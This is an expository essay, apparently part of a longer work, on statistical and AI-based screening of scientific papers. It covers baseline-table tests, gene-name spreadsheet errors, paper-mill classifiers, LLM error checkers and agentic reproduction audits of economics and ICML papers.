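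Bolland, Avenell and colleagues (2019), in *Rounding, but not randomization method...*, found that neither correlation nor skewed data distorted the distribution of baseline p-values. This is consistent with the previous point because that distribution consists of individual p-values. Correlation doesn't make an individual p-value more likely to be extreme, but it makes the p-values within a trial extreme together, which matters once someone combines them. Rounding does distort individual p-values. If the average ages of Brown's two groups had been reported in whole years, both would be 43 and the p-value would be 1.

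Carlisle's first formula, which he had used against Fujii, was wrong. Carlisle and colleagues (2015) tested it on simulated trials in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables* and corrected it. The case against Fujii still stood, since seven of his trials were still flagged at the strict threshold in 2017. Anyone building a screen for unlikely data would benefit from running such a simulation first, because it shows how often the screen flags honest data.

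*Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, by the statistician Adrian Barnett, describes a program that extracted the baseline tables of 2,245 trials and compared the differences between groups with the spread that random allocation should produce. In simulations, an older test based on p-values raised many false alarms on skewed, rounded and categorical data, and Barnett's model did better. On the real trials, some of the model's flags came from unusual table layouts or reporting errors. Barnett concluded that screening every submitted trial would be difficult because the tables vary so much, and suggested using the model on trials or authors already under suspicion.

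### Genes that turn into dates

A screen for suspicious patterns can be very precise if honest work almost never contains the pattern. Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". Biologists described the problem in 2004, and Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how common it was. Their program scanned Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. It treated a column as a gene list if the first 20 rows contained at least five known gene names, then searched the column for dates and for numbers in scientific notation.

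Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had such errors. The three researchers opened every flagged file and found only ten false alarms. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else in the file identified the genes, so a reader could not recover the original names.

After the study got a lot of attention, Ziemann and a new group of colleagues expected the errors to become rarer. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, ran an improved program on genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with gene lists, or 30.9%. The share stayed between 28% and 33% each year. The new sample covered far more journals than the first study, and the new program also recognised the five-digit numbers that Excel uses to store dates, which accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a subsample. The increase since the first study therefore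 doesn't mean that biologists had become more careless. Of the 3,470 papers the program flagged, 34 were false alarms, a precision of 99%.

Publicity failed because it did nothing at the moment the error occurred. Excel changed gene names without warning, users could not turn the feature off, and the damaged names were hidden among thousands of rows that few authors or reviewers read. Abeysooriya and colleagues add that journals had no system for catching the errors before publication.

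In 2020, the committee that names human genes renamed those most vulnerable to being converted into dates. SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. Old names take a while to disappear, though. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such files, found date errors in 28 of the 81 journal files from June 2022 that contained gene names. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the problem has been solved. Renaming human genes also doesn't help with many other species, or with spreadsheets in other languages. One paper listed the gene TAMM41 as "Jan-41", apparently because January is *tammikuu* in Finnish. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting to Excel that switches the conversion off, but users have to know about it.

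### Sequences that match the wrong gene

Many laboratory experiments use short pieces of DNA or RNA that bind to one particular gene, and papers print the sequence of letters along with the gene it is supposed to target. Seek & Blastn, a program by the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne, the computer scientist Cyril Labbé and colleagues, extracts both from a paper and looks up the sequence in a database. It flags the sequence if it matches a different gene or nothing at all. This check is closer to recomputation than Carlisle's test is, because an author can repeat the search.

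The program is most likely to go wrong in reading the paper, because genes have several names and it can attach a sequence to the wrong claim. A person therefore has to confirm each flag. In 2022, Park, West and colleagues checked the flags for more than 3,400 papers on human genes and confirmed at least one wrong sequence in 712 of them, about a fifth. They had chosen some of the papers from areas where they expected problems, so the share for gene research as a whole may well be lower. A wrong sequence can be a copying mistake, but it can also mean that nobody did the experiment.

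### Papers that read like fakes

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. They often work from templates, with stock sentences in which only the gene or the disease changes. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, used this repetition to search the cancer literature for possible paper-mill products. They collected 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and 2,202 presumably genuine controls. They used most of these papers to train BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, to tell the two groups apart from the title and abstract. The model scores each sentence and flags the paper based on the average score.

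The model caught 87% of the paper-mill products among papers it hadn't seen in training. It wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls in one test set (4%) and 27 of 3,100 in a second (1%). The group then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (nearly 10%).

Nobody knows how many of the flagged papers come from paper mills. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if the true share of paper-mill papers is 10%, around 30% of the flags are wrong. That would be about 78,000 papers that did not come from mills. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With the 1% rate from the larger test set, only about 8% of the flags would be wrong, or some 22,000 papers. These false-alarm rates may not hold for ordinary papers, because the control papers were far from typical.

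To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers chose their training controls from papers in four prestigious journals, papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and the most cited papers by Taiwanese authors. Only 101 of the controls (5%) came from institutions in China, all published in the four journals, while the paper-mill examples came largely from China. A model trained on this material could learn to recognise the paper mills' templates, but it could also separate the two groups almost as well by learning the phrasing and research topics of ordinary Chinese hospitals. The trained model flagged 36% of all cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States.

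Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but find some reassurance in a misleading comparison. Of the paper-mill products that the model missed, 90% had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers, which doesn't look like prejudice against Chinese authors. But about half of the test papers were controls, presumably with few first authors in China, so roughly nine in ten of the paper-mill products must have had one to bring the overall figure to 47%. A model that ignored nationality would therefore also have missed papers of which about 90% had a first author in China.

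The controls also weaken the other argument, that false alarms were rare (39 among 3,375 controls), because they included hardly any routine Chinese papers that the model could have wrongly flagged. A rule that flagged every paper with a first author in China would have caught around 90% of the paper-mill products in these tests, slightly more than the model did, and raised few false alarms. The model is clearly doing more than applying such a rule, because it left 64% of the Chinese papers in the full search unflagged. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies, including the one by Park and colleagues, had found dubious sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors. That is better evidence that it detects bad research. A direct test would need a large set of honest papers from ordinary Chinese institutions, and Scancar and colleagues suggest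 that future work verify such a set by hand.

They keep the model and its code private so that paper mills can't use them to rewrite their templates. Carlisle's method is public, and an editorial published with it warned that dishonest authors could easily learn to evade it (Retraction Watch, 2017). Andrew Klein, the editor of the journal that published both, replied that plagiarism software is freely available too and still catches people every week.

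Secrecy puts honest authors at a disadvantage. Someone flagged by statcheck can redo the calculation, but three journals are testing the cancer classifier on submitted manuscripts without telling authors when it flags them. A flag would be hard to explain anyway, because the classifier's developers can't identify which features of a text it responds to. An AI critic has the same defect if it only calls a paper "suspicious" and doesn't point to something in it that a person can check. The three journals do require their editors to look for other evidence after a flag, and they never reject a manuscript because of the classifier alone.

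## Having a language model read the whole paper

The cancer classifier judges a paper by its wording, and statcheck recomputes one kind of number. An AI critic can read the full text and name a particular mistake in a table, a proof or a definition. A model asked to find mistakes tends to report some that aren't there, so the usual design has one model list possible mistakes and a second reread the paper and remove those it classifies as false alarms. A further step rates the severity of the remaining mistakes or suggests a correction.

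*To Err Is Human*, the 2025 study of mistakes in published AI research, describes such a system. Five researchers from Together AI, NEC Labs America, Rutgers University and Stanford University built it on OpenAI's GPT-5. The first model looks only for objective mistakes, which have a clear right or wrong answer, such as a wrong formula or a contradiction between the text and a table. Its instructions rule out comments on novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments. The second model removes false alarms and marks some of the remaining flags as "potentially substantive", meaning that the mistake could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. Another step proposes a correction or returns "No immediate fix". Checking one paper costs less than 50 cents.

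Restricting the checker to objective mistakes makes its flags easier to verify but leaves out some of the worst faults a study can have. For example, the weak control group in the Mediterranean diet trial was a design choice, so a checker with these instructions would have had to ignore it.

### What the checker caught and what it misread

Some of the mistakes are trivial: one paper, for example, gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others take outside knowledge to notice. One paper says a well-known dataset contains 30 million pairs, and GPT-5 caught the error without a search tool and gave the correct figure of about 0.3 million.

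A more impressive example concerned a theorem about a neural network that turns a graph (a set of points, some of them connected) into a collection of numbers. According to the theorem, different graphs always produce different collections if each step in the network gives different outputs for different inputs. The model flagged one step of the proof, and a human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false. One counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. If the network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the old numbers with the new ones, both graphs give the collection 0, 1, 2, 3.

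In another paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Statcheck and GRIM could not have found either mistake, but a person who knew the mathematics still had to confirm both.

False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from a misread PDF. One paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the conversion to text dropped the square root, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n. In another case, the conversion lost the indentation that showed which "if" an "else" belonged to. A second model would presumably do little to prevent such false alarms if it reads the same faulty text. The researchers say that a person can usually recognise them quickly from the checker's explanation.

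### 2,500 machine-learning papers

The researchers ran the system on a random sample of 2,500 papers from two large AI conferences and a journal: 1,600 from ICLR (2018–2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021–2025) and 400 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, or TMLR (2022–2025). It raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper, and at least one on 2,481 papers (99.2%). Mathematics accounted for 54% of the flags, explanations and definitions in the text for 31%, tables and figures for 9%, and cross-references for 5%.

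To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, divided them among themselves, and judged all 316 flags. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers had built the checker themselves and knew that every item they judged was a flag. A stricter test would have used outside experts and mixed in some invented flags to see how often the experts accepted them.

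To measure recall, they made three copies of each of five papers they had published and planted six errors in every copy. They ran the checker three times on each copy, and on average it caught 60% of the 90 planted errors. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

With these two figures, the number of flags can be turned into an estimate of the number of mistakes. Write N for the average number of real mistakes per paper. The checker finds N × recall of them, which must equal the number of correct flags, or flags × precision. Therefore

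N = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

So the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, more than the checker flags, because the mistakes it misses outnumber its false alarms. This estimate depends on two shaky assumptions. The first is that the precision measured on papers with a potentially substantive flag, which averaged 5.3 flags each, applies to all 2,500 papers. The second is that the checker finds natural mistakes as easily as planted ones. That may be optimistic, since the natural mistakes had already survived peer review, and if the true recall were 40%, the estimate would rise to 9.7. Even if both assumptions hold, 90 planted errors are too few to measure recall precisely. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 50% to 70%, which puts the estimate between 5.5 and 7.8 mistakes per paper.

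*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that recall on its own benchmark of known errors reached 99% in July 2026, so the 60% figure is already dated. A calculation for newer models would need to use their own precision and recall.

### Which mistakes matter

About 27% of the 2,500 papers had at least one potentially substantive flag. The share was 24% at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR. This figure is more useful than 99.2% but less certain, because people and the model often disagreed about what was substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model marked 76 as substantive and the researchers marked 86, with only 62 in common. An editor who read only the model's substantive flags would have missed 24 of the 86 mistakes the researchers considered substantive.

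The researchers also disagreed with one another, and they advise caution with the exact counts. Part of the problem is that the definition of "substantive" covers both the overstated dataset, which could mislead a reader, and the invalid step that undermined three theoretical results.

The suggested corrections were useful but less reliable than the abstract of *To Err Is Human* implies. When the researchers tested the system on 240 confirmed mistakes, it proposed fixes for 207, and 157 of those were right. It therefore fixed 65% of the mistakes correctly. The abstract gives this rate as 75.8%, which is the share of proposed fixes that were right.

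### Are AI papers getting worse?

The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. In psychology, by contrast, the statcheck audit found that error rates had held steady or declined since 1985.

The number of flags may have risen simply because the checker had more text to read in later papers, since NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main PDF only in 2024. The researchers therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, and both the number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag still rose.

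That makes a real increase more likely but doesn't prove one. Ten pages of a recent paper may contain more formulas than ten pages of an older one. Counting errors per formula would correct for this, just as statcheck counted errors per p-value. The researchers also didn't report precision for each year. If newer papers use more notation that confuses the model, some of the increase could be false alarms.

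### Models that find "clear errors" almost everywhere

The number of flags also depends on the model and the question. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three freely downloadable models about 34,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from chemistry to the humanities. The prompt asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in the design or application of its methods, and told the model to leave out anything it was unsure about.

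Google's Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did so for 58% in *Humanities* and for 80% to 95% in the others. DeepSeek R1 often didn't follow the answer format, but where it gave a clear answer, it reported errors in 58% to 86% of the articles, depending on the journal. The rates generally varied more between models than between journals. In *Fractal and Fractional*, for example, DeepSeek R1 reported clear errors in 64% of the articles, GPT-OSS in 89% and Gemma 3 in 99%.

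Thelwall then looked informally at the claims about 30 articles. Some claims were wrong, and some were right but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to be sure about. The check was far too small to estimate precision, but it hardly supports the idea that nearly every article has clear errors in its methods.

When Thelwall asked the models whether journals had retracted the same articles, they wrongly said yes in only 55 of about 49,000 clear answers, so they weren't simply inclined to answer yes. A more likely explanation is that asking a model to find errors in a long text nearly always produces some, because every study has limitations and the model can describe any of them as an error.

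These models are smaller than GPT-5 and had no second model to remove false alarms. But there may be a milder form of the same pattern in *To Err Is Human*. The standard error of its average, 0.04 flags, implies that the number of flags per paper had a standard deviation of about 2. If every paper had the same expected number of flags and the counts differed only by chance, the standard deviation would be about 2.2. The number of real mistakes should vary more than that, because a long paper full of proofs has more room for them than a short experimental one.

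So GPT-5 may tend to list four or five problems in whatever it reads. This is compatible with a precision of 83%, because most papers could easily contain that many small mistakes. This tendency would also lower recall in a test with six planted errors per copy, and make the average number of flags a poor measure of how careful a field's researchers are.

### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

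Two earlier projects tried to check papers at scale before anyone had done much to measure how well models find errors. From late 2024, volunteers in the Black Spatula Project collected papers with known errors, tried different prompts and models on them, and recorded the results in shared spreadsheets. YesNoError, which has its own cryptocurrency, started at about the same time. It ran several agents on each paper, with each agent looking for a particular kind of error, and then used OpenAI's o1 model to combine their findings.

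According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers by March 2025, and YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000. The Black Spatula Project stated an error rate of around 10%, but its meaning is unclear, and it came without a sample size or a description of who had checked the flags. The article gives no error rate for YesNoError. Most of the flags on YesNoError's website still needed a human check, and the project hoped to pay people in cryptocurrency to do it.

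YesNoError's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers* lists 40,318 papers processed at an average cost of 30 cents, with problems in 1,333 of them (3.3%). Of the flagged papers, 1,256 had a problem with the writing and only 180 had one with the mathematics. Some flags are for misspelled drug names. Others are for leftover typesetting code in the text, or for a drug called "NLY01" that appears as "NLYO1", with a letter O in place of the zero. These are more likely to be faults in YesNoError's conversion of the PDF than in the papers. A few flags are about substance, such as one for a mouse study that lacked a control group for the unmodified bacteria. That could be a serious objection, but only a specialist could say.

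Both projects seem to have stalled. YesNoError's total was still 40,318 in December 2025, barely higher than in March. In May 2026 The Black Spatula Project's website still recommended models from 2024 and had no answers to its opening questions, including how many errors language models can detect and how serious those errors are. Others have continued to develop the technology, partly for use at an earlier stage of publishing. In October 2026, after trials on more than 15,000 manuscripts, Google released Deep Review, which looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims (Buntz, 2026, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*).

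### Old boiling points and false theorems

In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported that AI was proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. In one case, Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, China, was using AI to predict the boiling points of molecules, and some predictions conflicted with a trusted 75-year-old database. According to a Polish account, Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja analizuje prace naukowe. Odkryła coś niepokojącego*, Pios checked the literature by hand and found that the reference values were wrong. Some were misprints, and others came from outdated measurements made about a century ago.

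Like Carlisle's flags, this one showed only a conflict with an expectation. Pios at first suspected the model, but the original literature settled the question by showing where the wrong values had come from. The accounts of the case show that AI can find such errors, but they leave out how often a conflict turned out to be the model's mistake, so readers can't tell from them how far to trust the next flag. Geekweek also cites experts who warn that these tools often raise false alarms.

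Mathematics is an easier field for AI critics, because a flag can come with a proof that it is correct. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five flags were correct. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the functions involved, but added that the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples, which show that the published theorems are false as stated.

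Castillo-Ramirez values the method chiefly because the flags are quick to check. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check the claim in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper might take weeks. Five out of five is a small sample, and a checker that was right only 60% of the time would get all five right about once in 13 tries. As Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges, nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

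Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, ran a larger search in which an AI looked for counterexamples to the stated results of papers on the preprint server arXiv. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) grades the findings by severity. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, the AI found no counterexample in 36%. Another 28% had only an "edge" case, in which the intended meaning is clear but the literal statement has a gap, as when an author forgets to exclude zero. A further 30% had a minor error that is simple to repair, and 6% had a major one, meaning that a central claim needs reworking. The reported error rate could therefore be 64% or 6%, depending on whether it counts every paper with a false statement or only those with a serious problem.

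Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%) had a major error. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop. If so, such searches will find fewer and fewer mistakes of the kinds AI can detect, whether or not other kinds become rarer.

### What a count of errors leaves out

The scans described above flagged anywhere from 3% of papers to nearly all of them:

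| Scan | What counted as an error | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| yesnoerror | Any problem, mostly with the writing | 3.3% |
| Proofs and Prompts, papers before August 2026 | A counterexample of any severity | 64% |
| The same papers | A central claim that needs reworking | 6% |
| *To Err Is Human* | Any objective mistake | 99.2% |
| The same papers | A potentially substantive mistake | 27% |
| Thelwall, DeepSeek R1 | A "clear error" in the methods | 58–86%, depending on the journal |
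| Thelwall, Gemma 3 | A "clear error" in the methods | 97–100%, depending on the journal |

The differences are weak evidence of which papers are better. YesNoError used an older model and a different standard for what to flag, so its 3.3% doesn't show that biomedical preprints are thirty times as reliable as AI conference papers. To interpret such a figure, a reader has to know how an error was defined, what share of the flags experts confirmed, and how serious the confirmed errors were. Only *To Err Is Human* measured precision on a sizable sample, and its experts were the checker's own developers.

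An error labeled as severe still needs to be confirmed. An audit of astrophysics papers in November 2026 reported 872 "major errors", but human experts quickly rejected some of them, according to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026).

Confirmed figures can also lose their context when other people repeat them. 程 (2026) reported the result of the machine-learning study under the headline *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (roughly, "AI checks 100 years of papers! 99.2% of top journals have problems"). The study covered two conferences and one journal, and its oldest papers were from 2018. The article advises students who need a research topic to look for mistakes in highly cited papers, on the grounds that 99.2% of papers contain at least one. It mentions the checker's precision and the errors it missed only near the end. A student who followed the advice would probably find many mistakes,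 but most would be too small to change a paper's main conclusions.

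## Rerunning the code and data

The checkers described so far read a finished paper. Many researchers also publish a replication package, which contains the code and data needed to rerun the analysis, and running it can settle questions that the text leaves open. For example, a paper might report a t statistic of 1.90 with 38 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04. Statcheck can show only that these numbers conflict. If the authors' code produces a t of 1.90 and a p-value of 0.065, the printed p-value is wrong and the result isn't significant. If the code produces a t of 2.12 and a p-value of 0.04, somebody mistyped the t and the result is still significant.

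A rerun also covers steps that a paper may not mention, such as which participants the analysis dropped. It can't show that the data are genuine, though, because the code would also run on invented numbers.

### From broken code to fragile results

Sometimes the code doesn't run at all, perhaps because a file is missing or because it needs software that has since changed. How often a checker reports this depends on how much repair work it attempts first. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives its reviewing system a fixed budget for repairs, so at least every paper gets the same amount of help.

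If the code runs but its numbers differ from the paper's, the paper isn't necessarily wrong. The authors may have misprinted a result, but they may instead have uploaded an older version of the code, or the checker may have installed the wrong version of some software. In analyses that use random numbers, as most machine learning does, a small difference may be due to chance.

Code can also reproduce the printed numbers exactly and still contain a mistake. Suppose a survey asks 100 people how many hours they work each week, and the data file uses 99 to mark a missing answer. Ninety people answer, with an average of 38 hours. If the code treats the ten missing answers as 99 hours, the mean comes out at 44.1. GRIM can't catch the error because the sample is too large, and every rerun gives 44.1 again, so somebody has to read the code to find the mistake.

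Finally, the code may be correct, but the result may depend on a choice that other researchers would have made differently. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three language models rate how exposed the same work tasks are to AI. The average rating differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. When they used the ratings in a further analysis, the county-level estimates ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model's ratings they used.

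People disagree in the same way. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner describes a study in which 146 teams estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates were broadly similar, but the variation between teams was often about as large as the uncertainty from sampling. Readers should know when a result depends this much on the analysts' choices, but calling it an error would usually be unfair, since the authors made a defensible choice and computed its consequences correctly.

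### Human reruns of 110 articles

Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, runs the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to rerun published studies. Its teams checked 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share their data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims, according to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

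An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies it examined, not counting minor problems such as a missing software package or a broken file path. A checker that stopped once the code ran and the numbers matched would have missed many of these errors.

The teams also tried reasonable alternatives to the original analyses. Of the statistically significant estimates, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction, while the median effect was 99% of the published one. These figures are compatible because a barely significant estimate can lose significance without changing much. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% depends partly on who did the checking.

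Other journals would probably do worse. Brodeur et al. (2026) call their sample highly selective and say its reproducibility rate may be an upper bound. Nearly all the packages included cleaned data and the code that produced the results, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the cleaning code. For the rest, reruns started from the cleaned data, which may already have contained a mistake like the one with the 99s.

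### People, AI or both

In its AI Replication Games, the Institute for Replication compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams. The teams assessed the reproducibility of quantitative social science, looked for coding errors and tested how robust the results were. The study's own replication package, I4Replication's *Reproducibility, Coding‑Error Detection & Robustness*, has 27 scripts for the study's tables and figures. Comparing three kinds of team is useful because AI might help a person who supervises it closely but still do badly when it leads.

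But the study dates from 2025, which makes it a poor guide to current models. In the benchmark by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and recall reached 99% that July. Noticing errors in policy evaluations is a different task from the Replication Games, so these figures don't show how an AI-led team would do today, but they make the experiment worth repeating.

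Agents also become more accurate when they can run code. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, cite a benchmark of econometric tasks on which agents got 79% of the results right at first, and 97% once they could execute their code and correct it. The results are less impressive on published studies. The AI company K-Dense describes a June 2026 benchmark in which Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78% of 221 replication tasks from 54 social science papers. Anyone who uses such an agent as a checker needs to know how many of the remaining failures were the agent's errors rather than the papers'.

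### 4,452 packages from five economics journals

For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals, 4,452 in all. A language model then reran the original calculations and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78%), counting their appendices.

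That looks hard to reconcile with the human teams' success rate of over 85%. But the human figure counts claims, and the 78% counts articles with at least one discrepancy. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 100 numbers, and each has a 1.5% chance of differing from the rerun, independently of the others. The chance of at least one discrepancy is then

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

So the workflow could flag 78% of articles even if 98.5% of all published numbers matched. The real share of matching numbers could be higher or lower, since many articles contain far more than 100 numbers and discrepancies probably cluster in some of them. The statcheck audit's error rate was likewise higher per paper than per p-value.

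The abstract doesn't break down the 3,460 by size or cause, so readers can't tell how many articles have a wrong conclusion and how many have only a wrong third decimal. Some of the discrepancies are presumably the workflow's own mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and they keep improving it as they learn from individual cases, so the count can still change. This is especially true for appendices, where more of the computing remains. They say the workflow isn't meant to evaluate articles, and much of their interest is in improving them. In 496 articles, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models but doesn't endorse the results.

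A smaller exercise gives a rough idea of how many problems in such articles are serious. The research-verification firm Refine reviewed 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, for an article in *The Economist* quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). Several AI models, with a brief human check for serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. Only one paper in ten had a grave error. If the discrepancies in the replication packages are similar, most of them don't threaten a conclusion, but the two exercises checked for different things.

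Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A percentage change can be huge when the estimate is close to zero. If a paper reports an effect of 0.02 as indistinguishable from zero, a shift to −0.01 is a 150% change that leaves the conclusion as it was. The same percentage change in a paper's main result would be a serious problem, so the 963 articles are most useful as a list to examine more closely.

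### The best papers at a machine-learning conference

Reruns are harder in machine learning because a single experiment can require a huge amount of computing. In July 2026 the company SAI published an audit of all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more", reports that these were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded SAI. SAI's business is reviewing research, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses a lot.

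SAI's system downloads a paper's code, data and models, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper's claims. 程 reports that, of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers (37%) and at least 80% in only 8 (9%). 机器之心 gives the same counts out of 105 papers, which lowers the shares to 32% and 8%.

程 begins the article by saying that 58 of the 92 papers can no longer be reproduced. These are the papers that had no more than 40% of their claims confirmed. Some may have had a third confirmed, and an experiment that never ran counted against a paper just as a wrong result did.

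机器之心 also gives figures that partly separate the two. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. The median rises to between 42% and 50% after excluding experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. For example, if three of a paper's ten claims were reproduced and the experiments for another three never ran, the paper scores 30% by the first method and 43% (three out of seven) by the second.

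In that example, the code for four claims ran, but the results didn't match the published ones. This is more worrying than a missing file, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Incomplete instructions were a common problem in the audit, and an agent that has to guess a setting can easily get a different result.

Two of SAI's examples show how much the cause matters. One paper described a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but in the released model 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. This contradicts one of the paper's main selling points, unless the authors released a different version by mistake. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a "judge" model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script to compute the scores, so the package can't be used to check whether they are right.

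Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can now repeat their experiments exactly. That is a good reason to prefer models that researchers can download and keep, but it isn't evidence of a mistake in the papers.

Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code, and the other 64 were largely not checked this way. This gives authors a reason to withhold an imperfect package, since sharing it risks a low score. An audit should report papers without code as a separate group, so that readers don't mistake missing code for a lack of errors.

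Cost is another obstacle. SAI estimated from Google Cloud's list prices that the median cost of fully rerunning one of these papers would be about $8,900. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each to rerun, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Having GPT-5 read a paper for errors, by comparison, cost less than 50 cents.

### When two reruns disagree

A public challenge covered far more ICML papers with far less money for each. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to run a coding agent on a paper and publish a log of the results, which an automated judge checked. The first 750 participants to ask each received $20 of computing credit.

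Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. Many other attempts were inconclusive because something was missing or the test was too small.

Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. At least one team in each conflict was presumably wrong or had tested something different, so a single failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper. Human reviewers rejected some apparent falsifications and upheld others, including findings that one theorem was flawed and that one paper's code trained the model toward a different goal from the one in its theory. Authors contacted by the organisers confirmed several of the findings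 and began corrections.

A small test can also appear to confirm a claim it doesn't test. One log in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, Ighomena, concerns a claim that a system for recommending AI agents also works on a marketplace it wasn't trained on. In the test, the model solved four of five maths problems. The log records this as "directionally consistent" with the claim, though also as "toy-scale", but solving maths problems has nothing to do with recommending agents. The slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* call this kind of failure "run ≠ claim".

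Short experiments can also support a false claim. Abid mentions counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, which a test that stopped early would have missed.

### Finding the cause

程 rightly warns that failing to reproduce a paper is very different from showing fraud. It is also different from showing an error. Until someone finds the cause, "could not reproduce" is a finding about the replication package and the attempt to run it, and a checker should word its flag accordingly. For example, it could write, "The script for the main table needs a file that isn't in the package." The authors can check that in a minute and fix it by uploading the file.

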